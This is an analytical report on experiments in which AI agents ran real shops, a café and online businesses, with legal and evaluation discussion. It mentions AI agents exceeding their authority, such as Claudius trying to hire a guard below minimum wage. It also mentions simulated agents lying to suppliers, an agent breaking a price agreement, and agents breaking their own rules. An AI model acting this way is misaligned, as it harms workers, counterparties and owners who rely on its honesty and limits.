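For the harder task, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a retail space in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. It put an agent called Luna in charge of opening a shop there and running it profitably, with a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Suleyman's test starts with the same sum but requires the AI to turn it into $1 million.

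Luna hired painters it found on Yelp, commissioned a mural, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and recruited two full-time workers. It watches the shop through security cameras, and customers can speak to it by phone. The shop sells books, candles, games and prints.

Luna's mistakes began on the first day, when it had scheduled nobody to work (SFist, 2026). Another appears in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report based on an article in Der Spiegel, describes a history of the atomic bomb on sale for $48, with a label underneath showing the regular price of $25. Luna had originally wanted no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it about every item, but the staff labelled the goods anyway. By September Luna had still not obtained permits for the awning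 and the shop sign.

Luna has also made at least one good decision, which was to let local artists and traders sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop on terms it negotiates. Some of these deals are on consignment, so the shop pays for an item only after selling it. This is sensible for a shop with little cash and few customers.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still had to approve any decision Luna made. Felix Carson, who works at the store, told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. Luna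 has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

Both Luna and Carson may be right. Luna can place every order while Carson makes most of the small decisions that keep a shop open, such as ignoring a request to check the back room when nobody else can watch the till. A public log of these decisions and who made them would show which ones affected sales.

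### What the shop has earned

Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Schäfer reports that after about four months, the shop had sold 800 items and just under $62,000 of the $100,000 was left. The figures below also come from Schäfer's report, except for the rent and the stock, which Good Morning America reported in April.

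| Item | Amount over about four months |
|---|---|
| Sales | $25,000 |
| Cost of running the AI models | $26,000 |
| Rent, at about $7,500 a month | $30,000 |
| Stock, counting only purchases up to April | $15,000 |

Sales averaged about $6,250 a month, less than the rent, so Luna would have lost money even if the goods, staff and AI had cost nothing.

The true loss is probably larger than the fall in Luna's balance. The three costs in the table add up to $71,000, which is $46,000 more than sales, but the balance fell by only about $38,000, so Andon Labs seems to pay some of the bills itself. The table also leaves out wages, which would come to about $28,000 over four months for two full-time workers at $20 an hour.

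With those wages, the shop would need about $21,000 a month to pay for rent, staff and AI. If goods cost half their selling price, it would have to sell $42,000 worth a month, almost seven times what it sells now. At its average price of about $31, that means roughly 45 items a day instead of seven.

The AI bill of $6,500 a month comes to $78,000 a year, which would cover much of a human manager's salary. Anthropic did not report the AI bill for its office shop, so readers cannot tell whether that shop would have stayed profitable after paying it.

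When SFGate's reporter visited in September, Luna had $60,000 left. The shop was empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, though the reporter thought the location was good for foot traffic. Carson was not allowed to sell the reporter an Olipop soda, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it opened the shop. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) still named that model on August 15, but *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 five days later. Andon Labs may have replaced the model in between, or one of the reports may be wrong. Either way, stronger Claude models existed by mid-2026, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of how the best ones would perform. However, Fable 5's poor result in Vending-Bench 2 suggests that a stronger model would not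 necessarily sell more.

### The dismissal

In August 2026 newspapers reported that Luna had fired a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Under a policy Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna had forgotten the policy, and for months it issued warnings and arranged extra training without taking any contractual action.

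*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) draws on Andon Labs' own account of the case. The worker once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker announced a trip to a store that would have left the shop unattended.

Andon Labs eventually intervened. It told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

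Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. However, asking whether someone is the right fit is a rather leading question. If the replays included that question, they tested whether a model will dismiss someone when prompted. They would not have tested for Luna's earlier failure to connect months of lateness with its own rules.

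Without help from Andon Labs, the shop would presumably have kept opening late, so any sales it has gained since then are partly due to that help. Luna was then hasty in choosing a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, staffed by human baristas and managed by an AI agent called Mona. News reports identify Mona's model only as Google's Gemini, a family that includes both cheap, fast models and Google's best, and they do not mention any change of model. It is therefore unclear which model the café's results reflect.

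Mona started with a little over $21,000. PBS reported that about a month later the café had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 was left. Mona had therefore spent about $22,000, although some of that must have gone toward setting up the café.

Mona handled the preparations well. It arranged the utilities, obtained permits and advertised for staff, according to PC Gamer. It was much worse at ordering supplies. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf visible to customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame".

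The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. At ten customers a day using two napkins each, the napkins would last 300 days. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the café had no sandwiches. Petersson blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, which eventually excludes the records of earlier orders. This looks easier to fix than bad judgement. A program could reorder bread every afternoon, and Claudius improved when Anthropic gave it better stock records.

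Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November 2026 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's model costs matched or exceeded the takings. The lack of customers is a bigger problem than the cost of the model. If nine people spend $8 each, the café takes $72, which would not pay one barista for a full day even if the model were free. Much of an agent's work, such as checking stock and reading messages, costs about the same for nine customers as for 90, so with ten times the trade, the same model bill might be a tenth of sales.

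### What real people add to the test

Unlike in the simulations, where agents lied to suppliers, customers in Anthropic's office lied to the agent, Claudius. During a vote on a name for Claudius's boss, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed the claim, confused the name with the job, and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. CEO-Bench's customers respond to price and quality according to formulas, so they would never try to deceive an agent this way.

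An agent running a real business also has to obey laws that nobody has listed for it. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Later, after someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A simulated shop would probably have let both deals through unless its designers had thought to include the relevant laws.

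In Stockholm, Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which PC Gamer says Swedes do not accept. An agent can break a custom like this without affecting the month's accounts, but the café may later lose its best barista as a result.

Staff can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Andon Market's workers added the price tags that Luna did not want, and any sales those tags brought in count toward the shop's total. The worker who kept arriving late lost the shop sales, though Luna's forgetfulness may have made the lateness easier to get away with. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. That is right for the workers, but it means Luna does not risk being unable to pay them, which is one of the hardest parts of running a small business.

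### What one shop cannot show

Nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison, so it is unclear how much of Andon Market's loss is Luna's fault. Many good shopkeepers lose money in their first few months. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of shops with good managers and 95% of shops with bad managers make a loss in those months. Someone who had thought Luna equally likely to be good or bad would then put the chance that it was bad at only 54% after learning of the loss. The atomic bomb book at nearly twice its regular price and the forgotten attendance policy are better evidence of bad management, because a good human manager would rarely make either mistake.

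Luna didn't choose the lease either. Andon Labs did, before the test began. Rent of $7,500 a month for three years comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's starting money of $100,000. A careful founder with the same money might have refused to sign and sold the same goods from a market stall. High rent can make a shop fail whoever manages it, and a good manager's first decision is often to turn down an expensive site.

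Publicity also distorts the results. Some people visit Andon Market to see the AI, much as HustleGPT's followers visited an affiliate site they would otherwise never have found. Carson was about an hour into his shift when he spoke to IEEE Spectrum. Two customers had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

The café's sales suggest how quickly this interest can fade. In its first month it took in about $200 a day. In November it made fewer than ten sales a day, which would have had to average more than $20 each to match that, a lot for coffee and a sandwich. A new café with an unusual manager and worldwide press coverage was always likely to have its best month first, though the weather or the missing sandwiches may explain some of the fall.

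Publicity can also keep customers away. The founders told Good Morning America that public reaction to the San Francisco shop was mixed, and some people who dislike the idea of an AI boss presumably shop elsewhere. Andon Labs gains from the attention even when the shop doesn't, since every article about the shop also advertises the company. Barmann calls the shop a stunt for this reason, but adds that it may show what ordinary workplaces will soon be like.

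If customers didn't know an AI ran the shop, most of the novelty would disappear. Hiding this from the staff would be much harder to justify, because people should know who decides their hours and whether they keep their jobs.

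## Online businesses handed to AI agents

Customers of an online business may never learn that an AI runs it, so curiosity should distort its results less than it distorted those of Andon Labs' shop and café. The start-up Skyfall AI uses its AI agents to run three small online businesses that it owns, and it keeps the businesses' names secret. Two other companies, Listen Labs and the General Intelligence Company, have published results for ventures that used their own agents. All three companies have products to sell, and they supplied nearly all the figures themselves.

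The ventures also test different parts of a founder's job. Founding a business means finding something strangers will pay for and winning the first customers. Growing it means winning more customers at a cost the business can afford. Running it means keeping the product working, answering complaints and paying the bills. An agent that takes over a candle shop with 500 regular customers has to run the shop and may grow it, but this doesn't test whether the agent can found a business.

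### A simulated theme park

Before buying any businesses, Skyfall tested how well existing models could manage an imaginary one. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that resembles the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. The player manages a park on a 20-by-20 grid. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or changing a price, and guests then spend the day in the park. An easy game lasts 50 days, while a medium game lasts 100 and requires the player to pay for research before building the better rides. The score is mostly the final cash plus the resale value of the rides and shops.

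GPT-5 was the best AI model in both the easy and medium games. It scored 8.8% as much as expert human players in the easy game and 4.4% as much in the medium one. Its medium-game score rose to 6.5% of theirs after 100 days of practice in a sandbox where it could undo its actions and give itself money.

These ratios exaggerate the gap. The human scores came from an online leaderboard, where people could replay the same park as often as they liked and share strategies. The models got the manual and, at most, 100 days of practice on other parks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues present the human scores as a ceiling rather than a direct comparison. People's first attempts would be a fairer standard, since a founder can't replay the opening of a business until it goes well. The models tested also date from 2025.

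The models' mistakes are more informative than the ratios. In the medium game, Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of their turns. Models other than GPT-5 paid to research an expensive roller coaster in 14 games but never built it in 13 of them. In one experiment, all three models tested scored higher when a simple rule chose where to put the rides and shops. A program trained by trial and error, without a language model but with some help from simple rules, scored 7.8% in the easy game, higher than every language model except GPT-5.

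Another experiment is directly relevant to the system Skyfall later built. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested whether a small model, GPT-5 Nano, played better with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after each possible action. GPT-5 Nano could use predictions for the next four steps before choosing its move. When the simulator itself supplied the predictions, GPT-5 Nano's score in the easy game rose from 0.29% to 0.96% of the human score. When another AI system supplied them, the predictions were bad enough that the score fell to 0.06%, lower than with no predictions.

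### The businesses Skyfall bought

In July 2026 Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small software business and turn it into "the first fully autonomous company". *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall was willing to spend up to $1 million and would also consider an online shop. Its AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually withdrew. The target was to double the business's revenue in six months (BetaKit, *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, 2026). Skyfall wanted a business with no more than about five workers, and promised those workers a "generous departure package".

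Skyfall's website invited offers from people who had "built a real product with paying customers", so the sellers had already founded the businesses. Skyfall's staff then chose which ones to buy, and that choice may matter as much as anything the AI does later. A neglected product with loyal customers and an old, low price could be easy for any new owner to improve.

By November 9, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put them under Steve-001, a network of AI agents. Skyfall gave its early results to the technology site The Next Web. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, the second was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

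The first result beats the July target with time to spare, if the target is measured by monthly revenue. But Skyfall has not published the dollar amounts. Suppose the business charges each customer $50 a month. Growing by 127.7% would take only 13 more customers if it began with revenue of $500 a month, but about 511 if it began with $20,000, which would be far more impressive.

Some of the growth may also have happened under the previous management. Skyfall AI announced that revenue grew 2.3 times "over the last quarter", but that Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so the quarter may have begun before Steve took over.

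The second business had been shrinking for five years and had gone through a period without any new paying users. Skyfall says revenue has now stabilised and new customers are arriving. That may be right, but revenue fell 3% in two months, which would also fit a continuing decline of about 17% a year. Monthly figures would show whether revenue dropped just after the purchase and then levelled off, or is still falling.

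Skyfall deserves some credit for reporting the weaker result. It plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. As with Suleyman's test, one success means less when there are many attempts. If any competent buyer had a 20% chance of doubling a business's revenue, someone who bought eight businesses would have about an 83% chance of doubling the revenue of at least one. Skyfall has not reported a comparison with human buyers of similar businesses, which would help.

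UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, gave the experiment a decent chance of working, but argued that doubling the revenue of a small software business would show that running one "was mostly administration all along", rather than that an AI can be a chief executive. This is a fair objection to the title, but administration is hard for agents too. Luna forgot its own attendance policy for months, and an agent that reliably administered a small company would be a large improvement.

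### How Steve works

Skyfall AI describes Steve's world model as a program, built from the business's records, that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. Before choosing an advertising campaign, for example, Steve can estimate the cost of each option and the sales it would bring. A proposal can include a forecast, a deadline and a level of confidence. Steve later compares the forecast with what happened and revises the model.

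This helps only if the forecasts are good enough, as the theme park experiment showed. A small business may have too few customers for reliable forecasts. If ten people visited a page last week and one bought something, the true purchase rate could easily be 2% or 30%. Publishing Steve's forecasts beside the results would give better evidence of its understanding than a rise in revenue, because luck can raise revenue but will rarely produce 200 accurate forecasts.

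Skyfall said it would open a public dashboard for each business, showing its goals, decisions and results but not its real name. Withholding the name protects the experiment from curious visitors, but it also prevents outsiders from trying the product or asking customers what they think of it.

Steve can also change its own instructions and code. During a website update, a growth agent assigned an engineering agent to put the new version online. The two kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the necessary access. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when two agents disagree.

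In a small human team, one person would probably have gone to talk to the other. Still, the repair compares well with the one at Anthropic's office shop, where people wrote the rule that made Claudius check costs before quoting a price. Skyfall AI did not say in its announcement how long the agents were stuck or whether a person noticed first. If Steve found the problem by itself, this is modest evidence that it can learn from its mistakes.

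### Revenue bought with advertising

Revenue targets are weaker tests online, where anyone with a credit card can buy customers through advertising. If a firm charges $10 a month and spends $60 on advertising for each new subscriber, then $60,000 of advertising adds 1,000 subscribers and $10,000 in monthly revenue.

Whether this was a good decision depends on how long the subscribers stay. If 5% cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $200. If 25% cancel, the average subscriber stays four months and pays $40, so the firm loses $20 on each one even if the service costs nothing to provide. Revenue is the same in both cases when the subscribers first sign up.

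An agent that spends enough of its owner's money could therefore double a firm's revenue in six months and still leave the firm worse off. Nothing suggests that Steve did this, but Skyfall AI's announcement gives no figures for advertising, the cost of running the agents or profit, so readers cannot rule it out.

### An app built from 2,000 interviews

Listen Labs, which sells market research based on interviews, had an agent try to found a business. The company's *Our intern built the first zero-person business* says that an intern called Veer told the agent to create a viral app using Listen Labs' interviews. He required it to use new image-generating models but did not suggest a product.

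The agent interviewed 200 people about everyday frustrations and found about ten that kept coming up. It then developed ten product ideas for each and asked people whether they would pay for them. People complained about chores and commuting but could manage them. Debt and jobs worried them more, but they did not believe an app could help. The agent settled on personal appearance, a recurring concern among 18- to 25-year-olds.

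The agent's first app, LooksMax, scored people's looks from a photo. In tests, 78% of people called such a score actively harmful, and 75% hesitated or refused to pay $1. The agent dropped the score and turned the app into StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colours. When people objected to paying $5 for eight reports, it cut the price to $3 and made the first report free. It also added links to shops, because 54% of users had asked for them.

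In the final week, the agent designed advertisements and ran them on Meta's platforms at a cost of $2,000. More than 400 people paid, and the app took in $1,293.

Revenue equals exactly 431 purchases at $3 each. If everyone paid that price, hardly anyone can have bought a second set of reports. Listen spent almost $5 on advertising for each customer and got about $3 back, so more customers would have increased its loss unless they bought again or advertising became cheaper.

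The $2,000 also leaves out the cost of the 163.2 million tokens the agent used and of an interview service that it got for free but an outside founder would have to buy. Paying each interviewee $1 would have cost more than the app earned.

Listen Labs admits that StyleFits is unprofitable and "really janky". But the experiment tested whether the agent could discover what people wanted, which Vending-Bench and Skyfall's purchases do not. The agent abandoned a product people disliked, and over 400 strangers then paid for the replacement. Those sales are better evidence of demand than interviews in which people say they would pay. They are still weak evidence that the agent could found a lasting business, since $3 is little enough to spend on a whim.

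The agent was also bad at using its own research. One of its early studies suggested that people would need to trust an app before paying for it. The agent ignored this when it built LooksMax, and 96% of testers saw no credible sign that the app would protect their privacy. The agent added one only after finding the same thing again several studies later. Listen Labs thinks a human researcher would have remembered the finding and designed the first version around it. Some models in YC-Bench similarly wrote themselves sensible rules and then broke them.

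### Two companies out of seven

The General Intelligence Company makes Cofounder, which gives users teams of agents for departments such as sales, finance and engineering. Bowden (2025) reported in *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses* that the company aimed, by 2026, to demonstrate a software business run entirely by agents.

In December 2026, Cofounder's maker reported that 28% of seven companies using Cofounder 3, or two companies, had earned revenue within two weeks. Even if the seven were typical of all companies that might use Cofounder, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 4% to 71%. The maker didn't report how much the two companies earned, so a single $5 sale to a founder's friend could count as revenue.

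Independent figures for such businesses are scarce. In June 2026 TrustMRR, which displays start-ups' revenue using data from the payment company Stripe, listed a business that calls itself "the company run by ai agents". Its agents supposedly propose ideas, vote on decisions and split the profits, and it had three active subscriptions. The record of the 15 real businesses that Andon Labs' agents devised does include the failures. All 15 lost money at first.

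### What people still did

Listen's "zero-person" business needed an intern to set the goal and other staff to carry out tasks that the agent wrote for them. The agent could not provide the selfie and identity document needed to open a Meta advertising account. It also could not enter the live keys, the secret codes that connected the app to its payment system and database.

Skyfall planned a similar division of labour. NextView, one of its investors, wrote that people would sign the legal paperwork, set up the initial systems and file the taxes, while the AI would manage pricing, growth and operations. Most of the human tasks are formalities, like the bank account and contracts that Suleyman lets a person handle.

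Approvals matter more, as they do in Suleyman's test. Steve checks each proposed action against rules about the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers. It then either acts, acts and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or stops. An owner might let it issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

According to Skyfall AI's announcement, the owner sets the direction and makes "business-critical decisions". In the same announcement, the company invites founders to have their products run "100% autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with the owner's role. The most useful figure would be how often the owner rejects the AI's proposals, since an owner who rejects most of them deserves much of the credit for the ones they approve.

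Cofounder has a looser rule. According to its website in mid-2026, agents needed approval for "potentially dangerous actions". Deleting a customer database would surely qualify, but setting a ruinous price might not.

These systems still seem to go further than earlier "AI CEOs". PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* mentions Mika, a humanoid robot that the spirits company Dictador appointed as its experimental chief executive. Mika was a decision-support tool, and human executives made the major decisions.

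### Whether an AI can legally found a company

Some hand-offs to humans would remain even if the AI could do every task perfectly. Under current American law, an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot own shares, hold property or be sued in its own name. Someone else has to own any company it creates.

An AI can still do most of the paperwork. On Y Combinator's website, a start-up called Result says it is working on a way to incorporate companies through a chat or an AI agent. But software that fills in the forms for a new owner does not own the company, any more than a lawyer who registers one for a client does.

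An AI can also make binding deals. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The contract binds the people or companies that use the software, so if a company's agent orders 10,000 candles by mistake, the company is billed for them.

The rules for management depend on the type of company. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Britain requires a company to have at least one human director. An American limited liability company, or LLC, by contrast, doesn't need a board, and its owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

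In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility could give an AI something close to legal personhood. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. If the company survives without any members, it can own property, sign contracts and go to court, with only the program controlling it.

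A uniform LLC law that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the law's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Others, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubted that the law allows a company to continue without members. Bayern also suggested forming two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member. A court might well reject either arrangement.

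In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and warned that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if the rules become inconvenient. States also compete for registrations, which gives them a reason to keep the rules loose.

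Even if Bayern is right, a person has to form the first company. After that, the AI could found others through its company, which would be a legal person and could own subsidiaries. For now, an AI that "starts" a company in Fridman's sense needs a person or an existing company to be the legal founder, even if that founder only signs the documents.

Someone also has to be responsible for what the company does. Skyfall's Kaheer Suleman says, "Humans should always remain responsible in some capacity." UNLEASH objects that this may leave a human bearing the consequences of a machine's decisions. The owner of a small software business can perhaps accept that, since the sums are small and the owner can switch the AI off.

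It would be much harder at a large public company, where the chief executive and finance chief have to certify that financial reports contain no untrue statement of a material fact. Fortune (2023) asked whether regulators would let an AI sign that certification. A person who signed instead would be vouching for accounts that reflect thousands of a machine's decisions. Fridman's billion-dollar company would face this problem if it sold shares to the American public, however well the AI ran it.

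In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids state authorities to grant legal personhood to an AI. In 2025 Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469, which would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A law like Utah's might not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person would be the LLC rather than the AI. Ohio's bill targets AI management more directly, but a founder could register the company in another state, as LoPucki predicted.

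## What the cases have in common and what a better test would require

No AI is publicly known to have made the main decisions in a real business and earned a profit, after all costs, for as long as a year. The cases fall short of this in different ways.

| Case | Who acted | What result counted | How long it had to last | What people did | Anything like a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test (2023) | An AI agent | $1 million from $100,000, through a retail platform | No minimum, but a deadline of a few months | Open the account, sign contracts, approve "various points" | None publicly known |
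| HustleGPT | Fall, on GPT-4's advice | As much money as possible from $100 | No minimum | Everything except the advice | No, $130 in the first days |
| Preseen's betting AI | The AI, by its founder's account | Not a formal test; $35 became $2 million | Seven months | Not reported in detail | Close to Suleyman's 2026 wording |
| Fridman's company | An AI, with human or AI staff | A value above $1 billion | No minimum | Could include any employee's job | None publicly known |
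| OpenAI's AGI clause (2023) | OpenAI, by selling AI | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | No period stated | Everything a large company's staff do | OpenAI never declared one |
| Medvi | Gallagher, with AI tools | A $1 billion valuation with one person | No minimum | Main decisions, medical care, drugs, shipping | No valuation, but $65 million profit in 2025 |
| GOAT and ai16z | Human creators, with AI agents attached | A market value above $1 billion | No minimum | Created the tokens and did most of the buying | Yes for the price, but neither was a company |
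| Simulated companies | AI agents | Mostly the final balance | Up to 500 simulated days | Designed the market | Often a profit, though simple programs beat most agents in CEO-Bench and AutoVend |
| Anthropic's office shop | Claudius | Profit | No minimum | Restocked, checked purchases, rewrote the rules | Mostly profitable weeks later on, AI bill not reported |
| Andon Market and Andon Café | Luna and Mona | Profit | No minimum | Served customers, corrected mistakes | No |
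| Skyfall's businesses | Steve | Double the revenue in six months | No minimum | Founded and chose the businesses, set their direction | One of three, profit not reported |
| StyleFits | Listen Labs' agent | A viral app | No minimum | Set the goal, opened accounts | No, $1,293 in sales after $2,000 of advertising |

None of the proposals requires the AI to maintain its result for a set period, though several set a deadline for reaching it. Suleyman's agent could pass the test and go bankrupt days later. In the cases involving the most money, Medvi and the two tokens, people also made most of the important decisions. Preseen's AI is the main exception, but it had no customers, staff or suppliers to deal with.

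### How an agent could pass without the ability

GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of its three CEO-Bench runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. Chen and colleagues published all three results, but a company that runs real ventures can leave its bankruptcies unreported. If ten agents gamble at fair odds, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes Suleyman's test, so an announced success means little without a count of the attempts. A better test would require the company to register every venture with an outside body before any of them opens, and would count them all in the result, including any that close in the first month.

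Success based on a momentary price is easier to rule out. A test should exclude valuations and require audited profit over a period long enough for a fad to end. Two years would have been long enough for GOAT and for Huang's imagined app.

Medvi's headcount of two left out most of the people who did its work. A tester should log the hours of everyone who works on a venture, whoever employs them, and should record decisions separately. An owner may save the business by spending ten minutes rejecting a bad product, while a courier's 40 hours a week delivering candles have no bearing on whether the agent can manage.

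Publicity brought HustleGPT most of its money, and it still brings visitors to Andon Market. Testers can avoid this by keeping the experiment out of the news until it ends, as Skyfall does by withholding its businesses' names. Staff should still know that an AI manages them. If the law requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with a machine, the agent must do so, but a notice on a help page won't attract publicity.

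Medvi also entered its market during a drug shortage, when a competent manager and a mediocre one might both have done well. Running ventures in unrelated markets reduces this problem, and so does giving human teams the same money to start similar businesses at the same time. Denrell and Liu, in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, cite the principle from economics that comparing a manager with others in similar settings removes the effect of shocks that hit them all. A simulation can match those settings more closely than a real market can. CEO-Bench uses a separate random number generator for each part of its world, so two managers can face much the same luck even if they make different decisions.

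Misconduct can raise profit, so a person has to look for it. Examples include Sol's broken price agreement in Vending-Bench Arena and the apparently invented doctors in advertisements for Medvi. A reviewer who reads a random sample of the agent's messages, contracts and advertisements would have a good chance of finding misconduct, and a venture that commits a serious breach should fail the test. The auditor should also set money aside for unsettled claims, such as the spam lawsuit that could cost Medvi more than its 2025 profit.

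Omitted costs can reverse a result. Andon Market's AI bill was slightly larger than its sales, and Anthropic's office shop might have lost money if it had paid for Claude. A test should also count free services, such as Listen Labs' interviews, at their market price.

### Why a bigger success can be weaker evidence

In their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued that more extreme success is not always better evidence of skill. A thousandfold gain, for example, may be no better evidence than a tenfold gain.

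In one of their simulations, which the health site The Doctor Will See You Now summarises, five million imaginary players each played 50 rounds. Each player had a level of skill and a level of dependence, which is how much a win or loss in one round affected the next. For a player with high dependence, an early win made a long winning streak likely. Average skill was highest among players with about 40 wins and fell as the number of wins rose towards 50.

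This happens because an extreme result is evidence about the game as well as the player. Skill alone rarely produces 50 wins out of 50, so a perfect score suggests that the player's later results depended heavily on earlier ones and that early luck led to later wins.

The same reasoning applies to businesses. Suppose half of all founders are able, and founders enter one of two kinds of market at random. In steady markets, able founders triple their money half the time and the others 10% of the time, and nobody more than triples it. In viral markets, 2% of able founders and 1% of the others multiply their money a hundredfold, and everyone else loses it. Then 83% of the founders who triple their money are able, compared with 67% of those who multiply it a hundredfold, so an investor looking for an able founder should prefer one who tripled their money.

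Some evidence from outside the models supports this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2023 study of 49,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with income up to roughly 600,000 kronor a year (about €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The study covered only men in one country, and a cognitive test does not measure motivation or social skill, which may matter more at the top.

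Denrell and Liu's argument depends on the observer not knowing how strongly past success increases future success in a particular market, and they say in their later paper that the argument "does not always apply". If everyone already knows that this effect is strong in a market, they learn nothing new about the market from a huge success there.

Even then, more success does not always indicate higher quality. In the later paper, Denrell and Liu show that products with middling market shares can be worse, on average, than products with small shares. A middling product probably had an early lead, and a good product with that lead would have gained a larger share. They found this pattern among action and adventure films, where average ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again.

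They also describe an experiment that shows how a single trial can mislead. Researchers built a website with 48 songs and let eight separate groups of people listen and download. When the site displayed popular songs at the top, early downloads strongly affected the final ranking. A song with middling independent ratings came first in one group, and someone who had seen only that group would have taken it for the best song. Apart from the simulated ones, every business in this report's table had only one trial.

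### How a capable agent could fail

Legal requirements and distrust can stop an agent even when it makes good decisions. For example, Meta's identity check kept Listen Labs' agent from opening an advertising account. A test can reduce these obstacles by supplying a human owner who signs the paperwork for any lawful decision the agent makes, but the owner can't make a supplier offer credit if the supplier distrusts the agent as a manager.

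Too little capital can also make good management look bad. A business might lose $10,000 a month in its first year while it finds customers, then earn $20,000 a month in its second, making $120,000 over the two years. An agent that starts with $150,000 would reach the profitable second year, but one that starts with $100,000 would run out of money after ten months.

Competition can remove an agent's profit without making it any less capable, as in the bookkeeping example for the AGI clause and in Preseen's betting on Kalshi. If agents that run online shops become common, each of them may fail a profit test that the first one would have passed.

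The businesses may also run on old or weak models, as Andon Market did for at least part of 2026. A failure is evidence about the model used, but about AI in general only if that model was among the best.

Commercial results can diverge widely from other abilities. In November 2026, Mona's café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On November 23, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

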